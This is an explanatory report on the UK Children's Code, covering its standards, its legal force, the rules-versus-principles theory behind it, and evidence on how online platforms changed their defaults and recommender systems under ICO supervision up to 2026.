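# Lessons from age-appropriate design regulation for governing general-purpose AI

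## What is an age-appropriate design code?

An age-appropriate design code is a set of legal standards for the design of online services that children are likely to use, especially for how those services handle children's data. The first was the United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code of 2020, usually known as the Children's Code. It contains 15 standards and covers services including social media, games, search engines, streaming, online shops and connected toys. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the code and enforces it.

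The code is part of data protection law. It governs what information companies collect and infer about children, whom they share it with and what they use it for. Ofcom regulates harmful content separately, under the Online Safety Act 2023. The two areas overlap in places. For example, the code applies to recommender systems (software that chooses what content to show each user, usually from data on past behaviour) because they use personal data, even though their output is content.

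### Why Parliament asked for a code

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept in its own version after leaving the EU, states in its preamble that children "merit specific protection" because they may be less aware of the risks of handing over their data. It largely leaves open what that protection should look like in a game or a messaging app. In 2017, while the House of Lords was considering the bill to fit the GDPR into British law, Baroness Kidron, a member without a party, moved an amendment to make the regulator set standards for age-appropriate design (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 11th December 2017*, 2017). Decision Marketing's *Lords act on 'eye-watering harvesting of kids' data'* described the target as the "eye-watering and inappropriate data-harvesting" that technology companies perform on young children. According to *Age Appropriate Design Code,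 Data Protection Bill* by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity that Kidron founded, a Conservative minister, a Conservative backbencher and the Labour and Liberal Democrat spokesmen supported the amendments. The government adopted them.

The result was section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which requires the Information Commissioner, the head of the ICO, to prepare a code on "standards of age-appropriate design". The Commissioner has very wide discretion to decide which standards are desirable in light of children's best interests, but must consult children, parents, child development experts and trade associations, and bear in mind that children have different needs at different ages. The government also gave the ICO a list of subjects to cover. According to the *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020) from DCMS, then the department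 for digital policy, the list included default privacy settings, location tracking, product placement, the resale of data and the strategies companies use to keep users engaged.

The ICO received 97 responses to a call for views in 2018 and more than 446 to a public consultation in 2019. Most respondents supported the aim. Some thought the code would be too prescriptive and would raise costs by forcing particular solutions on companies, and trade associations worried that the ICO was going beyond data protection. The memorandum includes a long set of reassurances for news publishers but no exemption.

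The ICO submitted the final text of the code in November 2019, and ministers laid it before Parliament on 11 June 2020. Neither House used its power to block the code within 40 days. The ICO issued it on 12 August 2020, and it came into force on 2 September 2020 with a 12-month transition period, the longest the Act allowed. The regulator and the courts did not have to take the code into account until 2 September 2021.

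### The 15 standards

The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the text of the code in its 2022 edition, gives each standard a number and a sentence or two of headline wording, followed by pages of explanation. Companies have to meet the headline standards, all of them, so far as they are relevant to the service. The explanation is there to help. Grouped by subject, with the code's own numbers, the standards are these:

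| Subject | Standard | What a service has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Design process | 1. Best interests of the child | Make the child's best interests a primary consideration in design |
| | 2. Data protection impact assessments | Assess and reduce the risks that its use of data creates for children |
| | 3. Age appropriate application | Establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk, or apply the standards to everybody |
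| Use of data | 5. Detrimental use of data | Avoid uses of data shown to harm children's wellbeing, or that go against industry codes, other regulation or government advice |
| | 8. Data minimisation | Collect and keep only the data needed for the part of the service a child is knowingly using |
| | 9. Data sharing | Disclose children's data only for a compelling reason |
| Settings and persuasion | 7. Default settings | Start children on high privacy settings |
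| | 10. Geolocation | Keep location tracking off by default, show clearly when it is on, and stop showing a child's location to others when each session ends |
| | 12. Profiling | Keep profiling off by default, and allow it only with protection against harmful effects, such as a feed of damaging content |
| | 13. Nudge techniques | Use no design tricks that lead children to give up data or weaken their privacy |
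| Information and control | 4. Transparency | Explain the use of data briefly, prominently and in language that suits the child's age |
| | 6. Policies and community standards | Keep to its own published terms, including any minimum age |
| | 11. Parental controls | Tell children about the controls, and show them when a parent is monitoring them |
| | 15. Online tools | Give children easy ways to use their data rights and report concerns |
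| Devices | 14. Connected toys and devices | Build in the tools that let the product meet the other standards |

A company may depart from four of the standards (default settings, data sharing, geolocation and profiling) if it can demonstrate a compelling reason, taking account of the child's best interests. The standard on nudges has no such exception. Some of the standards are more prescriptive than Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner at the time, suggested when she wrote in the foreword that they "do not ban or specifically prescribe". "Location off by default" is close to a rule, a requirement fixed in advance, whereas "best interests" is a principle, an aim that takes judgement to apply.

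Standard 6 has turned out to be more consequential than it looks. Most large social media platforms set a minimum age of 13 in their own terms. In *Information Commissioner's response to 'Growing up in the online world'*, a 2026 submission to a government consultation, the ICO argued that such a platform has no lawful basis for processing younger children's data, because its own terms exclude them.

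### Which services the code covers

The code applies to "information society services" that are "likely to be accessed by children". A child is anyone under 18, although the government's first announcement referred to under-16s. An information society service is, roughly, anything a company normally provides for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the user's request. The payment can come from advertisers, so free apps count. The code does not cover broadcast television, ordinary telephone calls, most public services, websites that only describe a high-street business, or online counselling. It does cover companies based abroad if they offer their services to people in the UK.

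The harder part of the test is the word "likely". Parliament chose it to cover services that children use in practice, because child protection regimes elsewhere had covered only services designed for children. The ICO reads it as "more probable than not". The answer depends on whether the content particularly appeals to children and what the company does to keep them out. The code applies if children are already a substantive and identifiable group of users. A company that decides it is outside the code should record why, and must reconsider if evidence emerges that significant numbers of children use the service. It can then either meet the standards or restrict access better. The ICO apparently thought companies needed help applying the test. RPC's *Updated ICO guidance on "likely to be accessed by children"* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the ICO updated its answers to common questions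 with a list of factors and case studies for social media and gaming.

### The best interests of the child

The phrase "best interests of the child" goes back to the UN's 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, whose Article 3 makes those interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The ICO interprets them as whatever is best for the individual child. It says designers should consider safety from commercial and sexual exploitation, health, emotional development, freedom to play and associate with others, the needs of disabled children, the role of parents, and the child's growing capacity to form views.

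These can conflict. Letting a parent read a 16-year-old's messages may improve the child's safety but damage their privacy, and the code gives no formula for weighing the two. The child's best interests are also "a" primary consideration, which is weaker than "the" primary consideration, so a company may still pursue profit and consider other people's interests. However, the ICO does say that a company's commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy.

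### What legal force the code has

Under section 127 of the Act, failing to follow the code does not in itself make anyone liable to legal proceedings. But the code is admissible in evidence, and a court or tribunal must take account of any provision that seems relevant to the question before it. The ICO must do the same when it carries out its functions under data protection law.

Suppose a mobile game shows the location of its 12-year-old players to strangers by default. To fine the company, the ICO has to establish that it broke the UK GDPR, most obviously the Article 5 requirement to process data fairly. Breaching the code's geolocation standard is not itself grounds for a fine, but the standard helps to show what fair treatment of a child would have been. The company can reply that it had a compelling reason or protected its players in some other way, though the code makes that defence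 harder.

If the breach stands, the ICO can use its ordinary powers under data protection law. It can issue warnings, reprimands and orders to change, and for serious breaches it can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO told companies in advance that those with a well-documented and reasoned case for their approach are more likely to get time to fix problems, while those that ignored clear evidence of children on their service, and of significant risk to them, are more likely to face formal action.

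### Impact assessments and age assurance

Two of the standards are procedures, and much of the rest depends on them. One is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of the risks that a use of personal data creates for people. The GDPR requires one before any processing likely to carry a high risk. The ICO considers that services covered by the code inevitably do such processing, so each needs a DPIA. The company describes what it does with data, consults children and parents where it can, explains why the processing is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks, chooses measures to address them and records the outcome. The code's list of risks extends well beyond privacy and includes grooming, bullying, compulsive use, lost sleep and economic exploitation. A risk can be high because some harm is very likely or because a less likely harm would be serious. A company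 that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the ICO before going ahead. Publishing the assessment is good practice but not compulsory, so outsiders often cannot tell how well a company has done it.

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. Under the ICO's definition, as reported in Allen & Overy's *ICO publishes updated opinion on age assurance*, it is used to keep children away from unsuitable content and to find out a user's age so that the service can adapt to it. The weakest method is self-declaration, where the user states an age and nobody checks. Stronger methods include estimating age from behaviour on the service, asking a specialist company for a yes-or-no answer, having an adult account holder confirm a child's age, and checking a passport.

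The code does not prescribe a method for age checks. A company weighs the risk its data use poses to children against how sure it is of its users' ages. If it is not sure enough, it can reduce the risk, improve its checks or give every user the protections meant for children. The last option matters because age checks use personal data. The ICO recommended against making formal identity documents the only way to prove age unless the risks warrant it, partly because some children have none and partly because adults would lose privacy too. The code accepted self-declaration for low-risk processing, but in its 2026 submission the ICO called the method easy to circumvent and criticised some platforms for still relying on it to enforce their own minimum ages.

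### What the 2025 Act added

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved part of the code's thinking into the law itself. Section 81 amends Article 25 of the UK GDPR, the article on building data protection into the design of a service. Since 5 February 2026 services likely to be accessed by children have had to take account of three "children's higher protection matters" in their design choices:

- how best to protect and support children who use the service
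- children's claim to special protection, since they may know less than adults about the risks and about what the law entitles them to
- the way children's needs change as they grow older and develop

Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* points out that this does not make the 15 standards binding law. But a company that gives these matters no thought now breaches the UK GDPR directly, whether or not it conforms to the code. The ICO considers that a service that already follows the code will probably satisfy the new duty.

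The ICO has not yet revised the code to reflect the Act. In September 2025, 5Rights Foundation wrote in *UK's Age Appropriate Design Code* that it expected the ICO to review the code in light of the Act. The ICO updated its general guidance on children's data on 15 May 2026, but a June article on Mondaq, a legal news site, noted that the update did not change the code. The article added that revisions were understood to be coming later and would have to go before Parliament first. Regulations passed in May 2026 also require the ICO to write a separate statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In *Five years of the Children's Code*, from September 2026, 5Rights calls on the government to put the children's code into primary legislation, arguing that enforcement has been too weak.

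### The codes that followed

The ICO's *Background to the Children's Code* lists the closest counterparts to the UK code: Ireland's *Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach to Data Processing*, issued by its data protection regulator, and the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which has been in litigation for much of its existence. 5Rights counts Maryland, Vermont and Nebraska among the other US states with similar codes. The EU has no code of this kind, but protects minors through the Digital Services Act, its general law on online platforms. Under that act, the European Commission is investigating whether platforms exploit children's inexperience through addictive design, according to Mondaq's *UK government commits to introducing social media restrictions for children*. Australia announced in 2024 that it would write a Children's Online Privacy Code based on the UK standards.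 The ICO lists that code as still in development at the Australian regulator, while in September 2026 5Rights named Australia as the latest country influenced by the UK code.

### Why regulators of general-purpose AI might look at this

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and companies build them into many products. Their regulators need one legal text to govern products with very different uses and users, and the ICO has been attempting this for children's data since 2020. The two fields also now share a regulator in the UK, where the ICO has obtained changes to data protection practices from 10 AI developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

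## What separates a rule from a principle?

A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. A driver knows the limit before setting out, but may learn what counted as reasonable only when a court reviews the journey afterwards. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow uses this difference in timing to define the two, treating a law as a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act and as a principle if a court or regulator settles it later. Kaplow calls a principle a "standard", which is awkward because several of the 15 standards in the Children's Code are closer to rules.

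Kaplow distinguishes when the law's requirements are settled from how detailed they are. A rule can be one line or forty pages long, and a court applying a principle can weigh one factor or a dozen. Lawmakers have to choose when to settle what the law requires, and the best choice depends largely on how often the same question will come up.

### The cost of deciding early or late

A good rule takes a lot of work to write, because lawmakers have to investigate the problem and choose an answer in advance. A principle takes less work to write but more to apply, because each company has to decide what it requires, often with a lawyer, and a regulator or court has to do so again if there is a dispute.

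Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a principle costs 20 to write and 5 per case to apply. The rule costs 80 more to write but saves 4 per case, so the total costs are equal at 20 similar cases. Beyond that, the rule is cheaper.

| Similar cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the principle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
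| 100 | 200 | 520 |

A case here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, and most cases never reach a regulator. Thousands of apps have a location setting, and each raises much the same question of whether the setting should be on or off by default, so Kaplow's reasoning favours a rule.

The answer changes when the cases differ from each other. Suppose the 100 cases fall into five types of 20, and each type needs its own rule. Five rules cost 500 to write and 100 to apply, a total of 600, compared with 520 for a single principle. Lawmakers could instead write one rule for all five types, which would cost 320 less than the principle, but it would give the wrong answer in some cases, forbidding harmless conduct or permitting harmful conduct. If each wrong answer costs 40, the saving disappears once the rule produces eight more wrong answers than the principle would.

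Fast-changing technology shortens the life of a rule. With ten cases a year for six years, a rule that lasts the whole period costs 160 and a principle costs 320. If lawmakers have to replace the rule every two years, they write it three times and its total cost rises to 360. Replacing it every year raises the total to 660. The principle doesn't need rewriting as long as its aim stays the same, but companies have to work out again what it means for each new product, so its cost per case probably rises.

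These totals also don't show how the costs are divided. The legislature or regulator pays to write a rule, while companies bear much of the cost of interpreting a principle, so a regulator short of money may prefer principles even where rules would be cheaper overall. When it is expensive to find out what a principle requires, some companies will guess or not try to find out. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

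### Does precision make law certain?

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, disagrees with an assumption lawyers often make about what separates a rule from a principle. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) compares three ways to make a financial firm carry out customers' orders promptly.

A simple "bright-line" rule might give a firm one business day to complete any customer order of under 10,000 securities. Anyone can check whether the firm has complied. But some customers would do better if the firm spread their order over a longer period, and a firm that wants more time can combine small orders until they pass the threshold. A detailed rule can add definitions and exceptions to deal with these problems. It fits the aim better, but it will still have gaps, and its parts are more likely to conflict as it grows. A principle would state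 the aim directly by requiring the firm to treat customers fairly, although applying it may mean weighing as many factors as the detailed rule lists.

Precision adds certainty only up to a point. After that, Black argues, certainty depends on whether companies, regulators and courts share an understanding of what the words mean. A vague duty that the regulator and the industry have discussed for years can be more predictable than a precise one if nobody knows how the precise duty's exceptions fit together.

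The Australian regulation scholar John Braithwaite took the argument further, first in *Rules and principles* (2002) and then for tax law in *Making tax law more certain* (2003). The 2003 paper accepts that rules make law certain in simple, stable areas, but proposes that principles override rules in complex, changing ones. The legislature would first define overarching principles that bind taxpayers, including a general principle against tax avoidance, and then write rules for the complicated area. It would also specify that if a rule and a principle conflict, the principle binds and the rules only help people to apply it. A scheme that satisfied every rule but defeated their purpose would therefore fail. Taxpayers would no longer gain from finding gaps, which would remove much of the reason to keep adding rules to close them.

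The Children's Code partly follows this structure, because its standards only help the ICO and the courts apply the UK GDPR's binding duty of fairness. A company's compliance with the wording of a standard is good evidence of fairness but does not guarantee it.

Detailed rules can also draw attention away from their purpose. According to the Star Tribune's review of *The Rule of Nobody* by the American lawyer Philip Howard, Australia replaced hundreds of rules for nursing homes, such as a minimum floor area per resident, with broad requirements such as a "homelike environment". The homes reportedly improved measurably because staff and owners could think for themselves. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a newspaper's summary of a book by a campaigner against excessive rules, but it illustrates the effect that supporters of principles hope for.

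### Gaming and the unforeseen

Black uses the term "creative compliance" for obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. It is a problem for any precise requirement, including numerical targets, and she cites studies of British hospitals that gamed central government targets. Duties to act fairly or with integrity are much harder to game because they have no exact wording to exploit.

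A company could turn location sharing off by default in a children's app, then show every new user a large bright button that turns it on. The default would comply with the code's standard on geolocation, but most children could still end up sharing their location. The standard on nudge techniques is there partly to prevent this, and it needs looser wording because nobody can list every possible screen design in advance.

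Principles also cover conduct that nobody foresaw. Black's main example comes from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks and financial markets through thousands of pages of rules and 11 general principles. Five traders in Citigroup's London office developed a program that placed sell orders for government bonds on many European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices and disrupted several markets for days. They broke no rule, since no rule-maker had imagined such a strategy. The FSA relied on only two principles, one on care and diligence and the other on organisation and risk management. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profit.

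Critics can read the same case as an argument against principles, because Citigroup could not have consulted any text that described the offence. They can argue that principles let regulators decide after the fact what companies should have done. The FSA's handbook dealt with part of this objection, since it required the regulator to show that a firm had been at fault, and private parties could not sue over a breach of a principle. But any law flexible enough to cover an unforeseen act will still give less warning than a law that names the act.

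### What principles demand of a regulator

The financial crisis tested the FSA's principles-based approach soon after the regulator had begun promoting it. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) shows that the FSA had been using one name for two quite different practices.

The FSA was demanding with firms that sold financial products to the public. It derived six outcomes from one principle, the duty to treat customers fairly. Firms had to show that they achieved these outcomes at every stage from product design to after-sales service, and had to send mystery shoppers to check their own sales teams. The FSA mostly checked that large banks had reporting lines and risk systems, and left business decisions to management. Politicians were pressing it to keep regulation light so that London would not lose business. Its supervision of Northern Rock, the mortgage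 bank that had to seek emergency support in 2007, was meant to be "close and continuous" but was remote and occasional.

After the crisis, the FSA kept its 11 principles but changed how it supervised firms. Hector Sants, its chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA increased its supervisory staff by 30% and raised its fines. It also began to interview candidates for the most influential jobs in financial firms. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 people.

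Black concludes that the wording of a rulebook is a poor guide to how a regime works in practice. She cites the legal scholar David Kershaw, who compared the British and American accounting provisions relevant to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The provisions were almost identical, and the two systems differed mainly in how people applied them. Black thinks the FSA's problem with the banks may have been that it was not principles-based enough, since it never used the intensive method on them that it used on retail firms. That is plausible, though she does not measure whether retail customers were treated better as a result.

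The financial crisis did not vindicate detailed rules either, since in Black's account every major regulatory technique failed at least once. Ford similarly argues in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* that principles are risky without an effective regulator, but that rushing to write more rules would be the wrong response. A UK government study comparing rules with broad regulatory goals also links the choice between them to the regulator's capacity and expertise.

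The type of company matters too. Black cites the regulation scholar Robert Baldwin, who argued that negotiation over principles works well with companies that understand their duties and mostly want to fulfil them. For companies that neither know their duties nor care about them, a bright-line rule is better because an inspector can point to it. Companies whose services children use include both kinds, along with many small developers that may mean well but have no legal department.

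### How guidance turns principles into rules

"Interpretive risk" is Black's term for the danger that a company will read a principle differently from the regulator. Companies reduce this risk by asking for guidance. If the regulator punishes every small mistake, it cannot resist their demands for guidance, and the principles turn into detailed requirements. Uncertainty about enforcement can make companies more cautious than the regulator intended, despite the common worry that principles let them do as they like. Regulators may also make principles more rigid themselves by settling into fixed interpretations.

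The FSA tried to control this process. It approved guidance written by industry bodies and described it as a "shield" but not a "sword". A firm could cite the guidance in its defence, but the FSA would not penalise a firm merely for departing from it. In theory, firms can still comply in other ways, but a cautious compliance officer will usually follow the guidance, so it works much like a rule. Sethi, in *Rules, Principles and the Added Value of Best Practice*, sees the same need for guidance in health research, where principles suit a complex field but are often not enough on their own.

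Kaplow's framework helps explain why a regulator might choose this route deliberately. Under the invented costs above, the regulator might issue a principle for 20, handle ten cases at 5 each, then spend 80 on guidance that cuts the cost of each of the next 90 cases to 1, for a total of 240. A rule on the first day would have cost 200, so waiting costs 40 more, but it lets the regulator write the guidance after seeing ten real cases. Waiting is worthwhile if that experience prevents mistakes that would have cost more than 40.

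The Children's Code spells out the GDPR's broad duties in more detail, and the ICO has since had to add guidance on the code itself.

### Where the 15 standards fall

Some of the code's standards are nearly rules, some are plainly principles, and others combine a fixed requirement with an open question about how well the company has met it.

| Place on the scale | Standard | What still takes judgement |
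|---|---|---|
| Nearly a rule, with an exception for a compelling reason | 7. Default settings | Whether the reason is compelling |
| | 9. Data sharing | Whether the reason is compelling |
| | 10. Geolocation | Whether the reason is compelling |
| Nearly a rule, without that exception | 11. Parental controls | Whether the explanation suits the child's age |
| In between | 2. Impact assessments | Whether the assessment is thorough and honest |
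| | 3. Age appropriate application | How sure of a user's age is sure enough |
| | 6. Policies and community standards | Whether the company does enough to enforce its own terms |
| | 8. Data minimisation | Which data the service needs |
| | 12. Profiling | Whether a reason for profiling by default is compelling, and whether protection against harm is adequate |
| | 13. Nudge techniques | When persuasive design becomes a trick |
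| | 14. Connected toys and devices | Whatever the other standards leave open |
| | 15. Online tools | Whether children can find and use the tools |
| Principle | 1. Best interests of the child | What is best for the child, and what may outweigh it |
| | 4. Transparency | Whether children understand the explanation |
| | 5. Detrimental use of data | What evidence of harm is enough |

A company that starts children on high privacy settings can treat the standard as a rule, but one that wants a different default must rely on the exception for a compelling reason. It then has to justify its choice by the child's best interests, which means applying the principle. Data sharing is the least rule-like of the three, because almost every online service shares some data and many companies will therefore need the exception.

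Age assurance falls between a rule and a principle because companies have to judge how accurate their checks must be, unless they give every user the protections meant for children. The standard on published policies is unusual because it turns a platform's own choice of minimum age into a fixed requirement.

### What the theory predicts

If Kaplow, Black and Braithwaite are broadly right, four things should appear in the record of the Children's Code and the regimes that followed it.

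The prediction is that companies changed default privacy and location settings sooner, and in more similar ways, than anything that depends on children's best interests. Many of those changes should fall close to September 2021, when the transition period ended. The prediction is wrong if companies redesigned their recommender systems just as quickly. Anyone with a test account can see a new default, but companies weigh children's interests in private, so a public list of changes will probably make the rule-like standards look more effective than they were.

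Companies are also likely to game precise requirements more often. Signs of this would be privacy settings that are on by default but that most children soon switch off after repeated prompts, or minimum ages that children get round with a false date of birth. The useful measure is how many children still have the protection months later, since almost every company can report that the setting exists.

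Penalties should mostly rest on facts that are easy to prove, such as a missing impact assessment or large numbers of 10-year-olds on a service whose terms exclude them. A fine based only on a failure to serve children's best interests should be rare. Regulators can rely more heavily on principles, as the FSA did when it based 44% of its enforcement actions in 2007–08 on principles alone, up from 30% a year earlier. But Black warns that the FSA was unusual, with extensive powers of its own and only a small role for the courts.

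When a new kind of product appears, the principles should apply to it without amendment, while rules written for older products will cover only the features it shares with them. The regulator should therefore take longer to decide a case about the new product than a dispute about a default setting, and companies should find the outcome harder to predict. It would count against the theory if the regulator settled such a case quickly and predictably using principles alone, or if the existing rules dealt with the new product adequately.

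## Did online services change, and which standards changed them?

In July 2021, two months before the Children's Code transition period ended, Instagram started making new accounts private for users under 16, and for users under 18 in certain countries. In August, YouTube announced that uploads by 13- to 17-year-olds would default to its most private setting, and that it would stop playing the next video automatically for them. Google turned off location history for all under-18s, with no option to turn it back on. TikTok had made the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private in January, and in August it turned off direct messages by default for new users aged 16 and 17.

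Nearly all of these are changes to default settings, and most came within weeks of the deadline. Both facts fit the predictions that follow from the work of Kaplow, Black and Braithwaite, but a few well-known examples can't show what companies didn't change.

### Counting the announcements

In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) tried to count every change of this kind. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, did the study for Digital Futures for Children, a research centre that the London School of Economics runs with the 5Rights Foundation. In late 2023 he asked 50 companies what they had changed for children since 2017, and why. Eight replied, with limited information. He therefore concentrated on Meta (Instagram and Facebook), Google (YouTube), TikTok and Snap (Snapchat), and collected the changes they had announced in blogs, press releases and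 policy updates up to early 2024. He logged each change separately, even when one press release covered several.

He found 128 changes, which he sorted by how they protect children:

| Type of change | How it works | Number |
|---|---|---|
| By default | The protection applies without anyone having to switch it on | 63 |
| Tools | A child or parent has to find the control and use it | 37 |
| Information | The service explains itself better or shows reminders, for example about screen time | 21 |
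| Support | Children get better ways to report problems and complain | 7 |

The companies announced 42 of the 128 changes in 2021, more than in any other year. Default changes rose most sharply, from 12 in the four years before 2021 to 25 in 2021 alone. Of those 25, 21 came in the summer or early autumn. Default changes made up 60% of all changes in 2021 and 44% in the other years combined.

Recommender systems changed later than default settings. TikTok announced in 2022 that it would keep videos with overtly mature themes away from children. In November 2023 YouTube limited repeated recommendations to teenagers of videos on certain topics, such as those that idealise particular body weights. Wood found that more of the changes to recommenders came in 2022 and 2023, and thinks the likely cause was the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, both of which deal explicitly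 with algorithms. If companies had redesigned their recommenders as quickly as their defaults, that would have counted against the theory.

The count measures announcements, so a major redesign and a small adjustment each count as one. It also misses major changes that Wood's team heard about but companies never made public. Companies that know regulators are watching have a reason to publicise what they do, so some of the 2021 peak may reflect more publicity rather than more changes.

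The companies did not credit the code either. Only five announcements mentioned legislation, of which four named the Digital Services Act and one named an EU directive on audiovisual media. Wood infers the code's influence from the timing of the changes and from how closely they match its standards. That is reasonable, although Wood may be predisposed to accept it, as a former employee of the regulator working in a centre co-run by the charity whose founder proposed the code. Instagram's higher age limit in certain countries is further evidence, because general worry about teenagers and social media doesn't easily explain why Instagram would treat 17-year-olds differently from one country to another.

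### Beyond the largest companies

Most services that children use lack the large legal teams that the biggest platforms employ to follow new regulation. The ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023) gives a better idea of how these services responded. The ICO's economists, rather than the staff who wrote the code, carried it out. They set out how the code was supposed to work, from guidance to awareness to changes in services to less harm for children, and looked for evidence of each step through research with providers, children, parents and teachers. The evaluation covers just over two years, so it provides little evidence on whether harm to children fell.

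Many providers had made changes because of the code. Their costs had fallen over time, and some saw benefits, such as having something to advertise. But the share of providers reporting recent changes fell from 37% to 27%, even though about half of providers thought more changes were needed. Some were waiting to see whether the ICO would enforce the code. The ICO also warned that companies might put off major changes until they retired an old product.

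Fewer than 1% of providers could pick out the true statements about the code. This complicates the debate about rules and principles. Kaplow argues for rules because people can easily find out what they require, but a developer still has to look. A precise standard on location settings does nothing for children if the developer has never read it. The companies that responded in 2021 were those most likely to have read the code closely.

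Only one in five parents had heard of the code, compared with 72% of teachers. Outside groups told the evaluators that enforcement was moving too slowly. According to the ICO's *Protecting children's privacy online*, the regulator had assessed 44 organisations against the standards and closed a number of cases with advice on what to improve. But it had done much of this work out of public view, so a company waiting for a sign of enforcement would have learned little from it.

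### Supervision from 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 the ICO began a supervision programme for social media and video platforms, using letters, questions and meetings and keeping its formal powers in reserve. It examined six areas. Two were the risks of recommender systems exposing children to harmful content and keeping them online too long. The other four were targeted advertising, private profiles, location settings and the use of data from children under 13.

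According to the ICO's interim review of the programme's impact, *Children's code strategy* (2025), staff posed as children of different ages to open accounts on 34 platforms. They went through the sign-up process, noted the settings and read the privacy information, but did not interact with other users. They rated the platforms for risk and then contacted 32. They raised concerns with 17 and sent questions to 24, of which 23 replied. The ICO sent four platforms a legally binding demand for information. It opened two new investigations during the period reviewed, and two platforms turned down a voluntary audit.

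The programme used the time of 45 people in 12 departments, equivalent to about 22 full-time staff. By the end of May 2025, the position in each area was as follows:

| Area | Platforms engaged | Made changes | Planning changes | No change needed | Dropped from the review or left the UK | Talks continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private profiles | 21 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
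| Location | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Age assurance | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Recommender systems | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The ICO credits its programme with changes at eight platforms, some of which appear in several rows. That is nearly three staff-years per platform, although the same staff also did research and prepared investigations that might produce results later.

In the private profiles row, the count rises substantially when planned changes are included, to 11 of the 21 platforms. Two platforms made changes for age assurance. One blocked accounts that had no date of birth until their owners supplied one, and the other applied the code's protections to all its users instead of checking ages.

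A count of changes is a poor measure of how well a standard works, because companies that already comply have nothing to change. The ICO's testers found no platform that shared a child's precise location by default, so platforms already met the most obvious requirement of the location standard before the ICO sent any letters. The four platforms that made changes fixed less obvious problems, such as profiles that filled in a user's location automatically. The ICO also found that 13 platforms already had some good practice in at least one area. It had previously rated 10 of them as medium or high risk in that same area, so testing from the outside gave the wrong impression even for settings.

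The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2025), published in December, reports that Twitch, Viber, Hoop and Dailymotion made the changes to privacy settings that the ICO had asked for, and that Vero and WeAre8 made some of them. Viber also turned off personalised advertising for under-18s. The ICO then announced that it was concluding its work on privacy settings, location and advertising. It would concentrate on recommender systems and under-13s, and begin checking the same kinds of settings in 10 popular mobile games.

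In August 2026 the ICO extended the programme by six months. MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026) reports that Snapchat had promised stricter age checks, and that Snapchat and Instagram had both improved their location features. Some mobile game companies had made early commitments on privacy, and the ICO was still considering action against six high-risk services over age checks. The summary mentions no changes to recommender systems.

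The ICO has also published rising estimates of how many children the programme has reached. The latest is close to 5 million "child users", but this counts a child once for every platform they use. In the interim review, the platforms that had made changes had 2 million child users in total, representing at least 747,000 individual children, or 6% of those aged 3 to 17 in the UK. Even the lower figure includes every child who used a platform that made a change, whether or not they noticed the change or were any safer.

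### Does the gap show that rules work better?

The supervision results seem at first to support rules. Platforms changed their defaults when the ICO asked, but none of the seven changed its recommender system. According to the interim review, letters worked well for default settings, but recommenders needed firmer methods.

The numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. In the four areas other than recommenders, the ICO counted 14 changes in 67 engagements, or about one in five. If each of the seven recommender platforms had the same chance of changing, there would still be about a 20% chance that none of them did.

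A more serious problem is that the ICO had not yet asked companies for much. On recommenders, it had reviewed research, called for evidence, assessed risks and sent questions. It had planned to write guidance on them but decided that its existing guidance was adequate. In 2025 it opened an investigation into how TikTok recommends content to 13- to 17-year-olds, which stalled when TikTok appealed against a demand for information. Companies have little reason to redesign a recommender before the regulator decides what is wrong with it. The zero in the table therefore mostly reflects how far the ICO's work had got.

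That slowness could still result from the code's vagueness. The ICO needed a year of fact-finding partly because the code doesn't specify what a good recommender looks like, whereas it can check whether a profile is private without such research. Black and Kaplow would both expect a principle to shift work onto the regulator in this way. But the ICO would also have needed to understand recommenders to write a sensible rule about them, so the delay may come more from the subject than from the form of the law.

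Another explanation is that some features are easier to observe than others. A tester can check a default setting in a few minutes, but to find out whether a recommender harms children, a regulator needs to know what data it uses, what it is designed to maximise and what it shows to thousands of different children over time. Rules tend to cover things that are easy to observe, so it is hard to separate the effect of a rule from the effect of visibility. The ICO's most effective tool also relied on visibility. Some platforms that had ignored its earlier approaches got in touch after it told them it would publish a table comparing platforms by name.

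Commercial value matters too, because changing a recommender can affect a platform's whole business. Recommenders keep people watching, and platforms sell that attention to advertisers. Most of the defaults were worth much less to platforms. Dailymotion told the ICO that its changes took a few hours of staff time, and X said its costs were mainly upfront engineering work.

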